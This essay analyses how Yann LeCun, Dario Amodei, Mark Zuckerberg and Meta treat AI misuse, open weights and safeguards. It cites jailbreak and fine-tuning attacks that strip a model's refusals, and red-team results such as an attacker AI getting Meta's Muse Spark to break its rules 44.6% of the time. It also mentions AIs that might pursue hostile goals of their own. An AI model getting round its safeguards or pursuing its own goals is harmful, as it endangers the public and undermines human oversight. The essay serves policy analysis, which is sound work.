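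This argument is serious and also affects his case on misuse. An assistant that filters out propaganda decides what its owner sees, so it protects the owner only if whoever controls it is trustworthy. If three companies ran all the filters, a government could change what billions of people read by pressuring them.

It is less clear that diversity requires publishing the most capable models. LeCun told the United Nations audience that many uses in farming need only fairly simple, small models. He also said that people will use the best system around, so open models that fell far behind wouldn't do much to break up an oligopoly. Both remarks are reasonable, and together they suggest that open assistants should be excellent at languages, news and everyday advice, but they don't show that these assistants need to be good at designing toxins. A developer who could filter out that knowledge could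 keep most of the diversity, though experiments with such filtering have had mixed results so far.

### What he has said since leaving Meta

In November 2025, shortly before LeCun left Meta, Anthropic described a large cyberattack that it said AI had carried out with almost no human oversight. Senator Chris Murphy called for tougher regulation. According to The Decoder, LeCun replied that companies like Anthropic were using questionable studies to frighten people into supporting rules that would shut out open models.

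His start-up, AMI Labs, works on a different kind of AI. He also helped start Project Tapestry, in which countries, universities and companies would jointly train an open model. Each partner would train on its own data and send the others only updated model parameters, so none would have to share its data. He hopes the model can outperform proprietary ones. In his UN keynote, he did not describe any test the model would have to pass before release.

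Most of that speech was about cultural diversity and national independence, but he also discussed misuse. He thinks people greatly overstate the danger from hackers and bioweapons, and he compared limiting access to AI for security reasons with limiting the printing press in the 15th century. The comparison works fairly well for a model that only answers questions but less well for an agent, because the reader of a burglary manual must still be willing to learn and do the work.

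LeCun gave his fullest answer on cyberattacks in the discussion after the speech. He argued that if a system can detect weaknesses, its owner can use it to strengthen their own defences. The outcome then depends on whether the good guys are "faster, smarter, better, more numerous than the bad guys". He first said "almost certainly yes", then corrected himself to "certainly yes", but gave no figures. Richardson (2026), who attended, reported a more modest claim in *UN Open Source Week 2026 Part 1*, that defensive uses tend to keep pace with offensive ones. Measured results from cybersecurity are a better guide than either version.

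A few days earlier, at the VivaTech trade fair in Paris, LeCun had said that email brought spam and scams and that "we fixed those too", according to French Tech Journal's *LLM-pilled*. Filters did make email usable, but people still lose money to scams, so email is more an example of tolerable losses than of a solved problem.

By November 2026 LeCun's attacks had become more personal. Faisal (2026), in *Yann LeCun Calls Anthropic's Dario Amodei a 'Medieval Obscurantist' in Open-Weights Feud*, quotes a post in which he accused Amodei of exaggerating dangers ever since GPT-2 to make open models illegal and stay in control. 观察者网's *图灵奖得主锐评Anthropic掌门人* (2026) recalls that in February 2019 OpenAI, where Amodei was then a research executive, at first published only a reduced version of its language model GPT-2, for fear that people would flood the internet with fake news. Cornell researchers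 later scored the credibility of the full model's writing at 6.91 out of ten, and that of a version with about half the parameters at 6.72, so holding back the full model can't have achieved much once the smaller one was out. That is a good reason to ask for evidence of marginal risk, but it is weak evidence about models seven years newer.

### Whether he accepts any limit

LeCun has accepted in principle that some models should stay closed. In his Senate testimony, given on Meta's behalf, he wrote that the benefits of openness don't mean "that every model can or should be open sourced", and he welcomed common standards for red teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. At Davos he said that Meta tested its models this way before release and forbade dangerous uses in the licence, but admitted some prompts would get around the models' training.

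He has held this position in looser terms since leaving. When the US government blocked foreigners from using Anthropic's Fable and Mythos 5 models in June 2026, he opposed the block, even though the models were closed and came from a company he often attacks. TechCentral.ie's *LeCun blasts Fable and Mythos bans* (2026) quotes his rule as "Safety yes, blocking the spread of knowledge no." He doesn't say in any of these statements which capabilities would make him withhold a model. When TIME asked whether Meta should keep publishing its models as they approached human-level intelligence, he said "the first-order answer is yes".

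### If language models are less limited than he thinks

LeCun worries little about today's models mainly because he thinks they aren't very smart. In an April 2026 lecture, he said that they "fool us into thinking they are smart" because they handle language well (Brown University, *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI*, 2026). He told the UN audience that the models almost never provide information that isn't in a textbook or library. He also argues that building a weapon is much harder than reading about it. On the Lex Fridman Podcast, he said that even 50 experienced engineers with precise instructions for a rocket engine would blow up a dozen engines before one worked.

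In January 2024 LeCun told TIME that language models "can't invent new things", but by June 2026 he accepted that they could do so "a little bit" in coding and mathematics, where a computer can check whether a result is correct. Hacking fits that description well, because finding a flaw in software is a coding problem and an attacker can check an answer by seeing whether the break-in works. So even on LeCun's account, the limits of language models offer little protection against cyberattacks, and he has to rely on the defenders being faster.

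He also told the United Nations audience that if language models scaled up to human-level AI, "you might be entitled to be worried". He calls them intrinsically unsafe because users can always jailbreak them. He sounded more confident in Seoul that October. *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박* (박, 2026) reports him saying that developers can fine-tune language models not to give dangerous answers. His claims about jailbreaking and fine-tuning are consistent only if fine-tuning stops casual requests but not determined users, who matter most for misuse.

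LeCun's long-term solution is to replace language models with what he calls objective-driven AI. Such a system would predict the consequences of possible actions, then search for a sequence that achieves its goal without violating its guardrails. The guardrails would be part of the search, so no prompt could make the system ignore them. He adds that this works only if the system predicts consequences accurately.

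Against someone who can only type requests, a guardrail built into the search could be much stronger than a trained refusal. But a person who downloads the system can edit the program to delete the guardrail, just as people removed the safety filter from Stable Diffusion. LeCun's design would therefore protect a hosted model much better than the open models he wants everyone to have.

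## Amodei's "Machines of Loving Grace" (2024): the benefits if the risks are handled

Amodei's essay *Machines of Loving Grace* (October 2024) is mostly about the benefits of AI. He describes what very capable AI could do for health, poverty, democracy and work within five to ten years. He worries about dictators, but he never discusses private individuals who use AI to hurt others.

### A world in which everything goes right

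Amodei begins by saying that he is imagining a world with powerful AI "if everything goes right". He then gives four reasons why he and Anthropic had written much more about risks than benefits. Market forces will deliver many of the benefits anyway, but people can still change how likely the risks are. Company leaders who praise their own products sound like propagandists. Some also talk like prophets. A science-fiction tone makes readers take the subject less seriously. He wrote the essay all the same because he thinks people need hope as well as fear.

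Amodei gave these reasons for having neglected the benefits, and they don't explain why this essay leaves out misuse. He did expect that he and Anthropic would keep talking a lot about risks, and Anthropic did so within days. In *AI #86*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reviewed the essay alongside an update to Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for handling more dangerous models. For the next level of capability, the company planned to tailor access to the expected users, screen requests and answers with classifiers, monitor conversations afterwards and respond quickly to jailbreaks. Mowshowitz noted that these measures focus on misuse, so Amodei's company was working on the problem even though the essay doesn't mention it.

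### A biologist that anyone could direct

Amodei uses "powerful AI" to mean a system that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner and can work alone for weeks. It can do anything a person can do through a computer, including ordering materials and controlling laboratory equipment. Millions of copies would each run at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed. He calls this a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" and thought in 2024 that it could arrive as early as 2026.

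Amodei says such an AI would be a "virtual biologist" that not only analyses data but also designs experiments and carries them out through robots or by telling people what to do. This undermines LeCun's reassurance that building a weapon is much harder than reading about it, because the AI could guide a novice through the practical work. Amodei doesn't draw that conclusion. He lists things that intelligence can't speed up much, such as the time cells take to grow, and these would slow an attacker as well as a researcher.

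The essay comes closest to describing a safeguard in that same list, where Amodei says that people can't do some things without breaking laws or harming others, and that "an aligned AI would not want to do these things". Taken literally, this means the AI would refuse to help a poisoner, unlike LeCun's, which serves whoever sets its goals. But Amodei makes the point to explain why progress will be slower than raw intelligence would allow. He doesn't discuss what happens when a user tries to trick the AI or fine-tunes it until it no longer refuses.

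### "Natural" infectious disease

Amodei predicts that AI will compress 50 to 100 years of biological progress into five to ten. One result would be reliable prevention and treatment of "nearly all natural infectious disease". The word "natural" excludes engineered diseases, and he doesn't say why he chose it. A footnote to "nearly all" is about drug-resistant strains in hospitals, and none of the footnotes mentions bioweapons.

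The qualification matters because an attacker can study the available vaccines and design a germ that evades them. Speed matters too. Amodei points out that regulators approved mRNA vaccines for COVID in nine months, and he thinks it arguably should have taken about two. Suppose 100 people catch an engineered germ and total cases double every week. After eight weeks, about 25,000 people have had it, and a vaccine could still protect nearly everyone else. If nothing slowed the germ, it would run out of people to infect well before the ninth month.

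Amodei expects AI to improve health almost by its nature, but he sees no strong reason to expect it to advance peace, because adversaries in a conflict can use AI too. An engineered germ that someone releases deliberately is a medical problem with an adversary, so his optimism about medicine doesn't automatically apply to it.

Amodei does discuss psychopaths, who may be prone to harming others, but as patients. He hopes AI will help to prevent or treat psychopathy, though he is unsure whether doctors could reshape an adult brain. Success might reduce the number of malicious users, but it wouldn't help with those who aren't psychopaths or who refuse treatment, and Amodei says elsewhere that he doesn't think it is ethical to force people to accept the benefits of AI.

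### The entente strategy

The essay discusses hostile actors in its section on peace and governance. Amodei writes that AI can help both the "good guys" and the "bad guys", and he worries most about propaganda and surveillance, which help autocrats. He divides the subject into conflict between countries and the contest between democracy and autocracy within each country. He doesn't discuss terrorists or ordinary criminals in either part.

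For conflict between countries, Amodei proposes an "entente strategy". A coalition of democracies would secure the supply chain for AI, build bigger systems quickly, and block or delay its adversaries' access to chips and the equipment for making them. It would use its lead to gain military superiority and offer the benefits of AI to countries that support it. He compares this offer to Atoms for Peace, a US programme from the 1950s that shared civilian nuclear technology. As more countries joined, the worst adversaries would become isolated, until accepting the same offer served them better than competing. He hopes the strategy could lead to an "eternal 1991", a lasting version of the period when democracy seemed to have won the Cold War.

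Amodei wants democracies to have a large lead in AI, even if only temporarily. This is a form of restricted access, and it depends on defenders having better AI than attackers rather than both sides having equal AI.

A lead in chips helps against a government that has to train its own models and run them on a huge scale, but not against a poisoner in a democratic country who subscribes to the coalition's best model. A malicious user elsewhere can wait for a rival developer to catch up and publish its model's weights. The entente therefore mainly gives defenders more time against private attackers.

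In an early 2025 interview with Jordan Schneider of the newsletter ChinaTalk, Amodei said the US should aim for a two-year lead over China, which he thought was the most it could hope for. American companies could then spend perhaps six months of that lead making their models safe. He also mentioned in passing that biological attacks by individuals were among the dangers US legislation might address.

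The Chinese company DeepSeek had just released a strong model with open weights. Amodei told Schneider that Anthropic had tested whether DeepSeek's models would produce information about bioweapons that is hard to find on Google or in textbooks. He said they did worse than basically any other model Anthropic had tested, with "absolutely no blocks whatsoever" against producing this information. He didn't think the models of the time were truly dangerous, but said models might become so later that year or the next. Chip controls could weaken or delay the next such model, but they wouldn't give it any safeguards.

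He also explained how the coalition could share the model's benefits without giving away weapons. It would host the model and rent it to people in China for work on drugs or energy, but block questions about hydrogen bombs or how to target nuclear submarines. The same controls could stop private users from getting answers to such questions. But good and bad uses can't always be separated, as the drug-design program MegaSyn showed, and a host may not be able to tell from a chemistry question how the user plans to use the answer.

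### Open release and personal AI

The essay never mentions open source or open weights, but its strategy implies a limit on open release, because a coalition that published its best model would be giving it to its adversaries. Amodei confirmed this when Schneider asked about open-source models. He didn't want China to get a very powerful model through theft or release, but he wasn't concerned about weaker ones. Otherwise, he thought people made too much of the difference between open and closed models.

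One passage in the essay fits awkwardly with hosted models. Srđa Popović, who helped to topple the Serbian leader Slobodan Milošević, has written about how to break a dictator's psychological hold on a country. Amodei imagines a superhuman AI version of Popović in everyone's pocket, which dictators would be "powerless to block or censor". Open weights could make such an AI harder to block, since governments can block a website more easily than they can find a file on a laptop. But Amodei told Schneider that he doubted whether some model weights on a flash drive would help a citizen to resist an autocracy with the biggest computing clusters. His doubt is reasonable, but it leaves open how the AI would get past the censors. An AI that can turn a crowd against a tyrant could presumably also turn one against an elected government, and Amodei doesn't say in the essay who would decide which crowds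 it may help.

In most of the essay, people receive what AI produces rather than directing the AI themselves. For example, the country of geniuses invents a malaria vaccine, and health workers give it to people. Someone could do much less harm with a dose of vaccine than with their own virtual biologist. Amodei can therefore promise benefits to everyone without the misuse problem that Andreessen creates by promising everyone an assistant. The exceptions are an "AI coach", an AI that helps people claim the public services they are entitled to, and the pocket Popović, which is the only one of the three that would give its user much power over other people.

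The essay still belongs with the other manifestos because it promises a much better life through AI and argues for a policy to get there. In October 2024, Axios compared it with a "similar manifesto" by OpenAI CEO Sam Altman and found both modest next to Andreessen's "Techno-Optimist Manifesto" of 2023. But Amodei's policy is about which countries should lead in AI, and he doesn't promise each person a country of geniuses.

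### Did he set the risks aside too easily?

Zvi liked much of the essay but said that it "assumes a can opener", a reference to the joke about an economist on a desert island who plans to open his tinned food by assuming he has a can opener. He thought readers could easily mistake a best case for a forecast. He also quoted Oliver Habryka, who compared the essay to planning light shows with nuclear explosions before anyone knows how to shape the blast. Liron Shapira complained that Amodei had reduced an intractable problem almost to a footnote. Andrew Critch defended the essay as a necessary answer to "What future are we fighting for?", though he agreed that it was not the best reading for people writing AI laws.

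These critics mostly worried about whether humans can control powerful AI at all. Solving that problem wouldn't stop malicious users, because someone who could shape a nuclear explosion perfectly could also aim it at a city. Zvi came closer to addressing misuse when he wrote that if people who look forward to having 100 million AI employees can have them, so can everyone else.

In a LessWrong thread about Amodei's essay, one commenter accused him of sharing only a filtered version of his beliefs and doubted that he would soon write an equally thorough account of the gravest threats. Others pointed to his 2023 testimony to the US Senate and his signature on a public statement on extinction risk. An Anthropic employee replied that, as far as they knew, everything in the essay reflected Amodei's honest beliefs. Amodei published an account of the threats fifteen months later in *The Adolescence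 of Technology*, which discusses malicious individuals at length.

### Objections to a lead for one bloc

Max Tegmark (2024) argues in *The Hopium Wars* that the entente would start a "suicide race". An arms race leaves the winner better off than the loser, but he thinks both sides would lose this race if either finished it, because companies are closer to building human-level AI than to controlling it. He also argues that a Western push to win would make China hurry, and that both would neglect safety.

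Amodei shares some of this worry. He told Schneider that if the US and China were level, neither could risk slowing down, and that a lead was the best way he could see to allow time for caution, though "it may be futile". He and Tegmark disagree partly about time. Amodei's plan works only if developers can make their models safe while the lead lasts, and Tegmark thinks it highly unlikely that anyone will find a method soon enough. By 2026 Amodei had written that chip controls, transparency laws and similar measures "are not enough".

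Another objection is that adversaries would anticipate the plan. Haydn Belfield, whom Zvi quotes, thinks they might respond with sanctions, cyberattacks or blockades instead of giving in. Amodei replied to Schneider that the US should negotiate from strength over how the whole world can benefit, and that crushing its adversaries wouldn't work. That reply describes how the coalition would use its lead, but doesn't show that rivals would let it gain one.

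Some critics don't trust the coalition itself. When Amodei made a similar case for chip controls in January 2025, 404 Media's *Anthropic CEO Says Limiting China's Access to AI Chips Is Existentially Important* objected that American companies want military uses for AI too. In response to his 2026 essay, Current Affairs called his division of the world into good democracies and bad autocracies "shockingly simplistic". This is a serious problem for a plan that gives one side military superiority, because a democracy can elect a leader who abuses that superiority.

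Amodei took the name "entente" from a forthcoming paper by the RAND Corporation, a US research institute. In a later RAND paper, *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) put less weight on winning. They want the US to prioritize avoiding disaster whatever course AI takes, partly by making its AI industry more resilient.

Tegmark's alternative would do more about malicious users than the entente. He wants each country to allow AI tools that meet national safety standards, with stricter standards for more dangerous tools, just as fentanyl is regulated more strictly than hammers. A model that could help a novice make a pathogen would face restrictions in the country that built it, whereas the entente restricts only the coalition's adversaries.

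## Meta's "Personal Superintelligence" letter (2025): power for everyone, care about open source

In the summer of 2025, Zuckerberg wrote two texts about personal superintelligence, one for Meta's staff and one for the public. He sent the staff memo on June 30, and Fortune published it two days later. In it he announced Meta Superintelligence Labs, which combined the company's AI teams under Alexandr Wang, the former head of Scale AI and Meta's new Chief AI Officer. Zuckerberg listed 11 researchers he had hired from rival companies and promised "personal superintelligence for everyone". He didn't mention misuse or open release, which isn't surprising in a staffing announcement.

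The second text is the manifesto, which Meta posted on July 30. In about 600 words, Zuckerberg writes that superintelligence is "now in sight" and that people should direct it towards whatever they value in their own lives. By contrast, he says, unnamed others in the industry want to direct it centrally, automate all valuable work and leave humanity living on "a dole of its output".

### What the letter commits Meta to

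Zuckerberg doesn't mention malicious users. On safety, he writes only that superintelligence "will raise novel safety concerns", and that Meta will need to be rigorous about mitigating them and "careful about what we choose to open source". In the next sentence, he returns to the aim of empowering people as much as possible despite these concerns.

Zuckerberg doesn't say what the concerns are. Nolan (2025), in *Zuckerberg says Meta needs to be 'careful about what we choose to open-source'*, included the danger that AI becomes a force for replacing large parts of society. But that phrase comes from a later paragraph about the industry's direction, and a company can replace workers with a hosted model as easily as with an open one. Zuckerberg's remark about open source makes more sense if he was thinking of what strangers might do with a copy of the weights, or what the copy might do by itself.

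This commits Meta to little. Meta will choose which models to publish and may withhold some, but Zuckerberg doesn't name a capability that would count against publication, a test for it, or a person who would decide. He also sets no limit on what a hosted assistant will do for its owner. He says it will help you "achieve your goals", but a few people's goals are to hurt others. He argues that progress has always come from people pursuing their own aspirations. That may be true of people in general, but he doesn't address how much damage those few could do if each had a superintelligence.

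Zuckerberg expects people to wear glasses through which their assistant sees and hears what they do all day. A company running such an assistant could have plenty of evidence that a user was preparing an attack. Zuckerberg doesn't say whether Meta would look for it.

### The answer he gave in 2024

Zuckerberg had given malicious users more attention a year earlier, in his July 2024 essay "Open Source AI Is the Path Forward", which defended Meta's policy of releasing the weights of its Llama models. As TIME reported, he distinguished unintentional harm from intentional harm. He thought open models would cause less unintentional harm because more people could inspect and improve them. To limit intentional harm, he relied on "large-scale actors", such as governments and companies, to police "less sophisticated actors" with their own AI. He argued that institutions with more computing power would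 be able to check bad actors with less, as long as everyone had similar generations of models.

This form of defender superiority rests entirely on computing power, since both sides have roughly the same models. Suppose a fraudster can run ten copies of a model and a bank can run 10,000. The bank can have a copy examine every payment, including any the fraudster's copies try to get through. This advantage helps because the money must pass through the bank. It would help much less against a blackmailer who uses ten copies to write threats and sends them privately to people who own one phone each.

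It also doesn't follow from the argument that Meta has to publish anything. A government can use a hosted model with more computing power than any criminal has, while the host keeps its safeguards for everyone else. If Meta publishes the weights, criminals get a copy without those safeguards. To justify that, Zuckerberg needs another premise, for example that criminals would soon get an equally good model elsewhere, or that it would be worse for a few institutions to control the best AI.

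Zuckerberg certainly believed the second of these. In April 2024 he told the Dwarkesh Podcast that he stayed up at night worrying more about an untrustworthy government or company with a super strong AI than about an AI doing something bad. The host, Dwarkesh Patel, asked how open models would prevent somebody from causing mayhem, for instance with a bioweapon. Zuckerberg answered that, in software, someone with a weaker AI will have less success hacking a system that a stronger AI protects. Patel asked what would happen if bioweapons weren't like that. Zuckerberg replied, "I don't know that everything in the world is like that." He suggested leaving some knowledge out of a model's training, and accepted that a sufficiently bad actor could be a risk if others had no AI to balance them.

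In the same interview, Zuckerberg said Meta would withhold a model if it showed bad behaviours that Meta couldn't mitigate. Showing some bad behaviour wouldn't be enough, since every product does. Patel pointed out that users can fine-tune an open model until its safeguards are gone, and Zuckerberg agreed. These two answers come close to ruling out open release for any model capable of something catastrophic, because a safeguard that an attacker can remove doesn't mitigate much. Zuckerberg didn't draw that conclusion, and was optimistic that Meta could keep publishing its models for the foreseeable future.

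Zuckerberg was already willing to hold a model back before 2025, but his letter that year drops his earlier explanation of how society would deal with people who abuse the technology. In the 2024 essay, which Nolan quotes, he called open source "necessary for a positive AI future", and wide release was part of his answer to bad actors. In the letter, he mentions open source only as something to be careful about, and Meta delivers superintelligence to everyone through its products. This greatly changes how users could misuse the technology, because users of a product don't get the model's weights.

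The letter's caution about open source is also hard to reconcile with Zuckerberg's earlier argument. If big institutions can check small bad actors whenever everyone has similar models, then more powerful models are no reason to publish less, and might even be a reason to publish more, so that nobody falls a generation behind. Zuckerberg may now think the argument fails for superintelligence, but he doesn't say so.

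### What he told investors

On the day of the letter, JPMorgan analyst Doug Anmuth asked Zuckerberg on Meta's *Second Quarter 2025 Results Conference Call* (2025) whether he had changed his mind about open source. Zuckerberg said his thinking hadn't particularly changed, and that Meta had always published some models but not others. He gave two reasons for withholding some. Models were getting so big that few outsiders could run them, so he wondered whether sharing them was "primarily helping competitors". And as Meta approached real superintelligence, it would have to take "a whole different set of safety concerns" very seriously.

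He had therefore given both a commercial reason and a safety reason within about a minute, and commentators disagree about which to believe. A columnist in Advisor Perspectives (2025) accepted that the sentence about being careful was about safety, but saw the letter as cover for a move to a closed product. Meta's actions over the next year give some evidence for both reasons.

### The thresholds in Meta's safety framework

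Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, published in April 2026 as a revision of an earlier document, covers much of what the letter left out. It opens with the letter's promise to put power in people's hands, then sets out when Meta won't do so. It addresses chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control over AI.

Malicious users finally appear here, in Meta's scenarios. One is a small cell of people with low or moderate skill using a model to carry out complex chemical or biological work. Another is a criminal group that automates long-running scams, from choosing the victims to laundering the money. Meta includes an outcome only if nobody could currently achieve it, at that scale or cost, without general-purpose AI. This comparison is demanding because many dangerous abilities would no longer look new if Meta instead compared its model with the AI that people can already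 download, as in an assessment of marginal risk.

Meta then rates each model before adding any safeguards.

| Risk level | What the model could do | What Meta undertakes to do |
|---|---|---|
| Moderate or lower | Has relevant abilities, but couldn't substantially contribute to a catastrophic scenario | May release it |
| High | Could substantially contribute to one if Meta released it | Release it only if safeguards reduce the risk to moderate or lower |
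| Critical | Could substantially contribute while still in development, or would uniquely enable a catastrophe that safeguards can't prevent | Continue development only if catastrophic risks are at acceptable levels |

Some of the tests behind these ratings have numerical thresholds. For cyberattacks, Meta starts with simple hacking puzzles and gives the model ten attempts at each. If the model's success rate is below 75% in every category, Meta rates its risk moderate or lower. Otherwise, Meta treats it as high risk until it has tested the model on realistic networks and large programs.

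For biological weapons, Meta gives an illustrative standard for a high-risk model's safeguards. The model should refuse or answer safely at least 80% of the time on a set of dangerous questions, and at least 40% of the time when testers use typical jailbreaks. The second figure is low, because a model could meet it while giving unsafe answers up to 60% of the time, and a determined user will try more than once. The standard is easier to defend for a hosted model if someone monitors its use, since repeated attempts may attract attention.

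Meta also requires more of safeguards on open models. Testers must assume that an attacker can train an open-weight model further, whereas they assume an attacker can only send requests to a hosted one. A model whose risk is acceptable only because it refuses harmful requests would almost certainly fail against an attacker who can retrain it. The requirement in effect limits open release, though Meta doesn't describe it that way, and it is far more definite than anything Andreessen or LeCun has accepted.

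The rules for cyberattacks also depart from the 2024 essay, in which Zuckerberg wanted everyone to have similar models. If a model becomes very good at finding security flaws, Meta will consider giving defenders, such as major software companies, access that others don't have.

Meta enforces the framework on itself, which is an obvious weakness. The Chief AI Officer, who approves releases, also leads the laboratory that builds the models.

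### Muse Spark

Meta released Muse Spark, the first model from the new laboratory, on April 8, 2026. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark* (2026) announced that the model was available in the Meta AI app and website, and that selected partners would get a private preview through an API (a connection that lets other companies' software use a hosted model). It also expressed the hope to "open-source future versions", but Meta did not publish Muse Spark's weights.

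According to Meta's *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report*, testers rated the model high risk because they couldn't rule out that, without safeguards, it would materially help someone make chemical or biological weapons. Under Meta's framework, that is enough to make safeguards compulsory, even without a finding that the model would help. Meta trained the model to refuse and set up systems to detect persistent malicious use and monitor suspicious users over time. The finished system refused or answered safely 98% of the time on a biological test, above the framework's 80% threshold.

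Muse Spark was less reliable against attackers who adapt. Another AI that kept changing its approach over several turns of conversation got Muse Spark to break Meta's content rules 44.6% of the time, compared with 37.6% for OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and 31.7% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. This test covered the content rules in general, and Muse Spark did better than both rivals on a separate test of jailbreaks for hacking. Still, the result shows how much Meta depends on being able to monitor users and cut them off.

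On July 9, Meta released Muse Spark 1.1, the first version with an API for developers in general, and let those in the United States sign up for themselves (Willison, *Introducing Muse Spark 1.1*, 2026). Meta's *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report* (2026) again describes a model that reached high risk before safeguards and moderate or lower risk after them. Within three months, Meta had given a much larger group access to a model it considered dangerous without safeguards, while keeping the means to withdraw it.

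### Safety or business

Meta could hardly have published Muse Spark's weights under its own rules, because it relied on refusals and monitoring to make the model safe enough to release. This is good evidence that safety concerns would have kept the model closed, but not that they were Meta's reason for closing it.

The order of events suggests that Meta's business reasons for closing its models came before its safety reasons. BusinessGhana's *Meta built its AI reputation on openness* describes a New York Times report from July 2025, before the letter, that leaders of the new laboratory had discussed abandoning Behemoth, Meta's most powerful open model, for a closed one. Behemoth had performed poorly in internal tests. Meta replied that its position on open source was "unchanged". That December, Bloomberg's *Inside Meta's Tilt From Open Source Toward Make-Money AI Model* (2025) reported that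 Zuckerberg was turning to a model that might be closed so that Meta could sell access to it. Meta published its findings on Muse Spark's dangers four months later.

Meta's incentives had also changed. In 2024, Zuckerberg said that releasing Llama didn't undercut Meta's revenue the way an open release would for companies that sell access to their models. That was a good reason to believe in his commitment to openness, but it no longer applied once Meta planned to sell access too.

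Zuckerberg's remark to investors about size doesn't explain the decision either, since Meta described Muse Spark as "small and fast by design". The added danger from publishing it may also have been modest. Meta tested the model on the steps that most often hold back would-be attackers and compared it with unnamed open models. Muse Spark scored higher than the best of them on chemical threats (66.7 to 53.3) but lower on biological threats (50.0 to 56.3), and the two tied on the practical side of carrying out an attack. These scores don't directly measure how much a model would add to an attacker's abilities, but they suggest that a malicious user could already download something about as helpful.

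Meta most likely began to close its models for commercial reasons and then found that its safety rules would have required it to keep this one closed anyway. The motive makes no immediate difference to users who want to do harm, because the model has the same safeguards either way. It matters more for what Meta does next, because a company that withholds weights to protect its sales may publish them when its strategy changes, while one that withholds them for safety should wait until a model passes the tests.

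Meta's plans fitted both commercial and safety motives. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported just before the launch that the company intended to publish versions of its new models later, after checking that they added no new level of risk, and to keep some of the largest ones proprietary. The largest models tend to be both the most valuable and the most dangerous, so keeping them closed doesn't show which motive decided it. Meta's decision about a small model that had little commercial value but failed the biology tests would be more informative. *Meta embraces open-source AI models again* (Nolan, 2026) reported that when Meta returned to open weights in August 2026, it began with models that can run on a laptop.

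## Amodei's 2026 essays: why a genius in every pocket needs safeguards

Six months after Zuckerberg's short letter, Amodei argued for safeguards in *The Adolescence of Technology*. The essay appeared on January 26, 2026, and runs to about 20,000 words, according to Kahn (2026) in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei’s 20,000-word essay on how AI ‘will test’ humanity*. Amodei imagines that 50 million geniuses suddenly appear somewhere in the world and asks what a national security adviser should worry about. The geniuses might have hostile goals of their own, or they might follow anybody's instructions, like "a country of mercenaries", and help terrorists.

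In his discussion of misuse, Amodei assumes that AIs reliably do what people want and that anyone can rent one. He calls a superintelligent genius in everyone's pocket "an amazing advance", but thinks it could also give a few people the means to kill millions.

### Motive and ability

Causing large-scale destruction requires both motive and ability. Amodei takes this idea from the computer scientist Bill Joy, who warned 25 years earlier of "a surprising and terrible empowerment of extreme individuals". Amodei thinks the risk from individuals and small groups stays fairly low as long as only highly trained people have the ability. A disturbed loner can carry out a school shooting but probably can't release a plague.

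Amodei suspects that people able to do great harm are even less likely than others to want to. Someone who could release a plague today probably has a PhD in molecular biology, a disciplined personality and a promising career to lose. There are exceptions. Theodore Kaczynski, the mathematician known as the Unabomber, evaded the FBI for nearly 20 years, and the cult Aum Shinrikyo killed 14 people with the nerve agent sarin in Tokyo in 1995. But neither used a contagious germ. Aum Shinrikyo tried and failed to produce anthrax and Ebola under Seiichi Endo, who had trained in virology.

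An AI that can guide anyone would break this link by giving the loner the virologist's ability without the virologist's reasons not to use it. Amodei worries less about facts a model might provide than about interactive help, which he compares to tech support. A novice could describe what went wrong, get a suggestion, and try again, repeating this for weeks or months.

Experts could also do more harm than before. Amodei's most extreme example is mirror life, organisms built from mirror images of the molecules in existing life. Existing organisms might be unable to digest them, so they could spread out of control. Scientists who warned about this in 2024 thought someone could create mirror bacteria within one to a few decades, and Amodei fears that an AI far more capable than today's could shorten that time.

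Many terrorists are fairly well educated, which seems to contradict the claim that ability and motive rarely go together. Amodei replies that if attacks are difficult, the people who succeed will be able ones, no matter how many less able people want to try. He thinks school shootings, which take little skill, suggest what would happen if AI removed the difficulty. This reply is sound, but it means we can't use a list of past terrorists to estimate how many unskilled people would attempt a biological attack if they could.

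### Whether anyone would go through with it

In 2023, sceptics said language models told people nothing they couldn't find on Google. Later they said models could explain the theory but couldn't help someone obtain a weapon. Amodei thinks they underestimated how quickly models improve, and reports that by mid-2025 Anthropic's tests suggested models were "perhaps doubling or tripling the likelihood of success" in several relevant areas. Others would rather stop attackers by screening orders for synthetic DNA. Amodei supports screening too, but as a complement to safeguards on AI.

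Amodei takes most seriously the objection that the people AI would help most may never choose a biological attack, or never finish one. A germ may infect the attacker, is hard to aim at particular victims, and doesn't suit the military fantasies of many violent people. Following instructions for months also takes patience that most disturbed people may lack. Amodei adds that murderers copy one another. Serial killing was common in the 1970s and 1980s and mass shootings spread later, though no new technology explains the change.

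Amodei still considers this "very flimsy protection". Motives can change for no reason, and ideological terrorists can be patient, as the September 11 hijackers were. Anyone who wants to kill as many people as possible has a reason to choose biology, and it only has to happen once. Copying could also raise the risk, because one successful biological attack might inspire others. Amodei would bet against an attack happening immediately after the means become widely available, but he thinks the risk over several years and millions of people is serious.

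Mowshowitz, in *On The Adolescence of Technology*, sums up the objection as "People Don't Do Things". He largely accepts it, since the world would already look very different if competent mass killers were common. But he points out that the harm from such attacks follows a power law, so a few events cause most of the damage. Many years without a major attack are therefore weak evidence of safety, and the first competent attempt could be a catastrophe.

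### How small chances add up

An example with invented numbers illustrates Amodei's argument, though he doesn't calculate the total risk himself. If a billion people use a very capable AI, one in 100 million of them is willing to attempt a mass killing, and each attempt has a 10% chance of success, then about ten people will try and on average one will succeed.

The chance of at least one success is lower than 100%, because an average of one success includes cases with none and cases with several. Any given user has a one in a billion chance of trying and succeeding. If users act independently, the chance that none of the billion succeeds is (1 − 1/1,000,000,000)^1,000,000,000, or about 37%, so the chance of at least one successful attack is about 63%. In general, if the expected number of successes is *n*, the chance of at least one is 1 − e^(−*n*), where e is about 2.718.

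| Chance that an attempt succeeds | Expected successes | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1 | 63% |
| 20% (doubled) | 2 | 86% |
| 30% (tripled) | 3 | 95% |

The result depends heavily on the share of users willing to attempt an attack, which is also the least known input. Companies can count their users, and researchers can test how much a model helps novices with laboratory work, but no one can measure by experiment how many people would start a pandemic. If one user in a billion is willing, tripling each attacker's chance of success raises the overall risk from about 10% to 26%. If one in 10 million is willing, a successful attack is almost certain even before the tripling. The calculation also assumes that attackers act independently, so it would be less reliable if some copied others.

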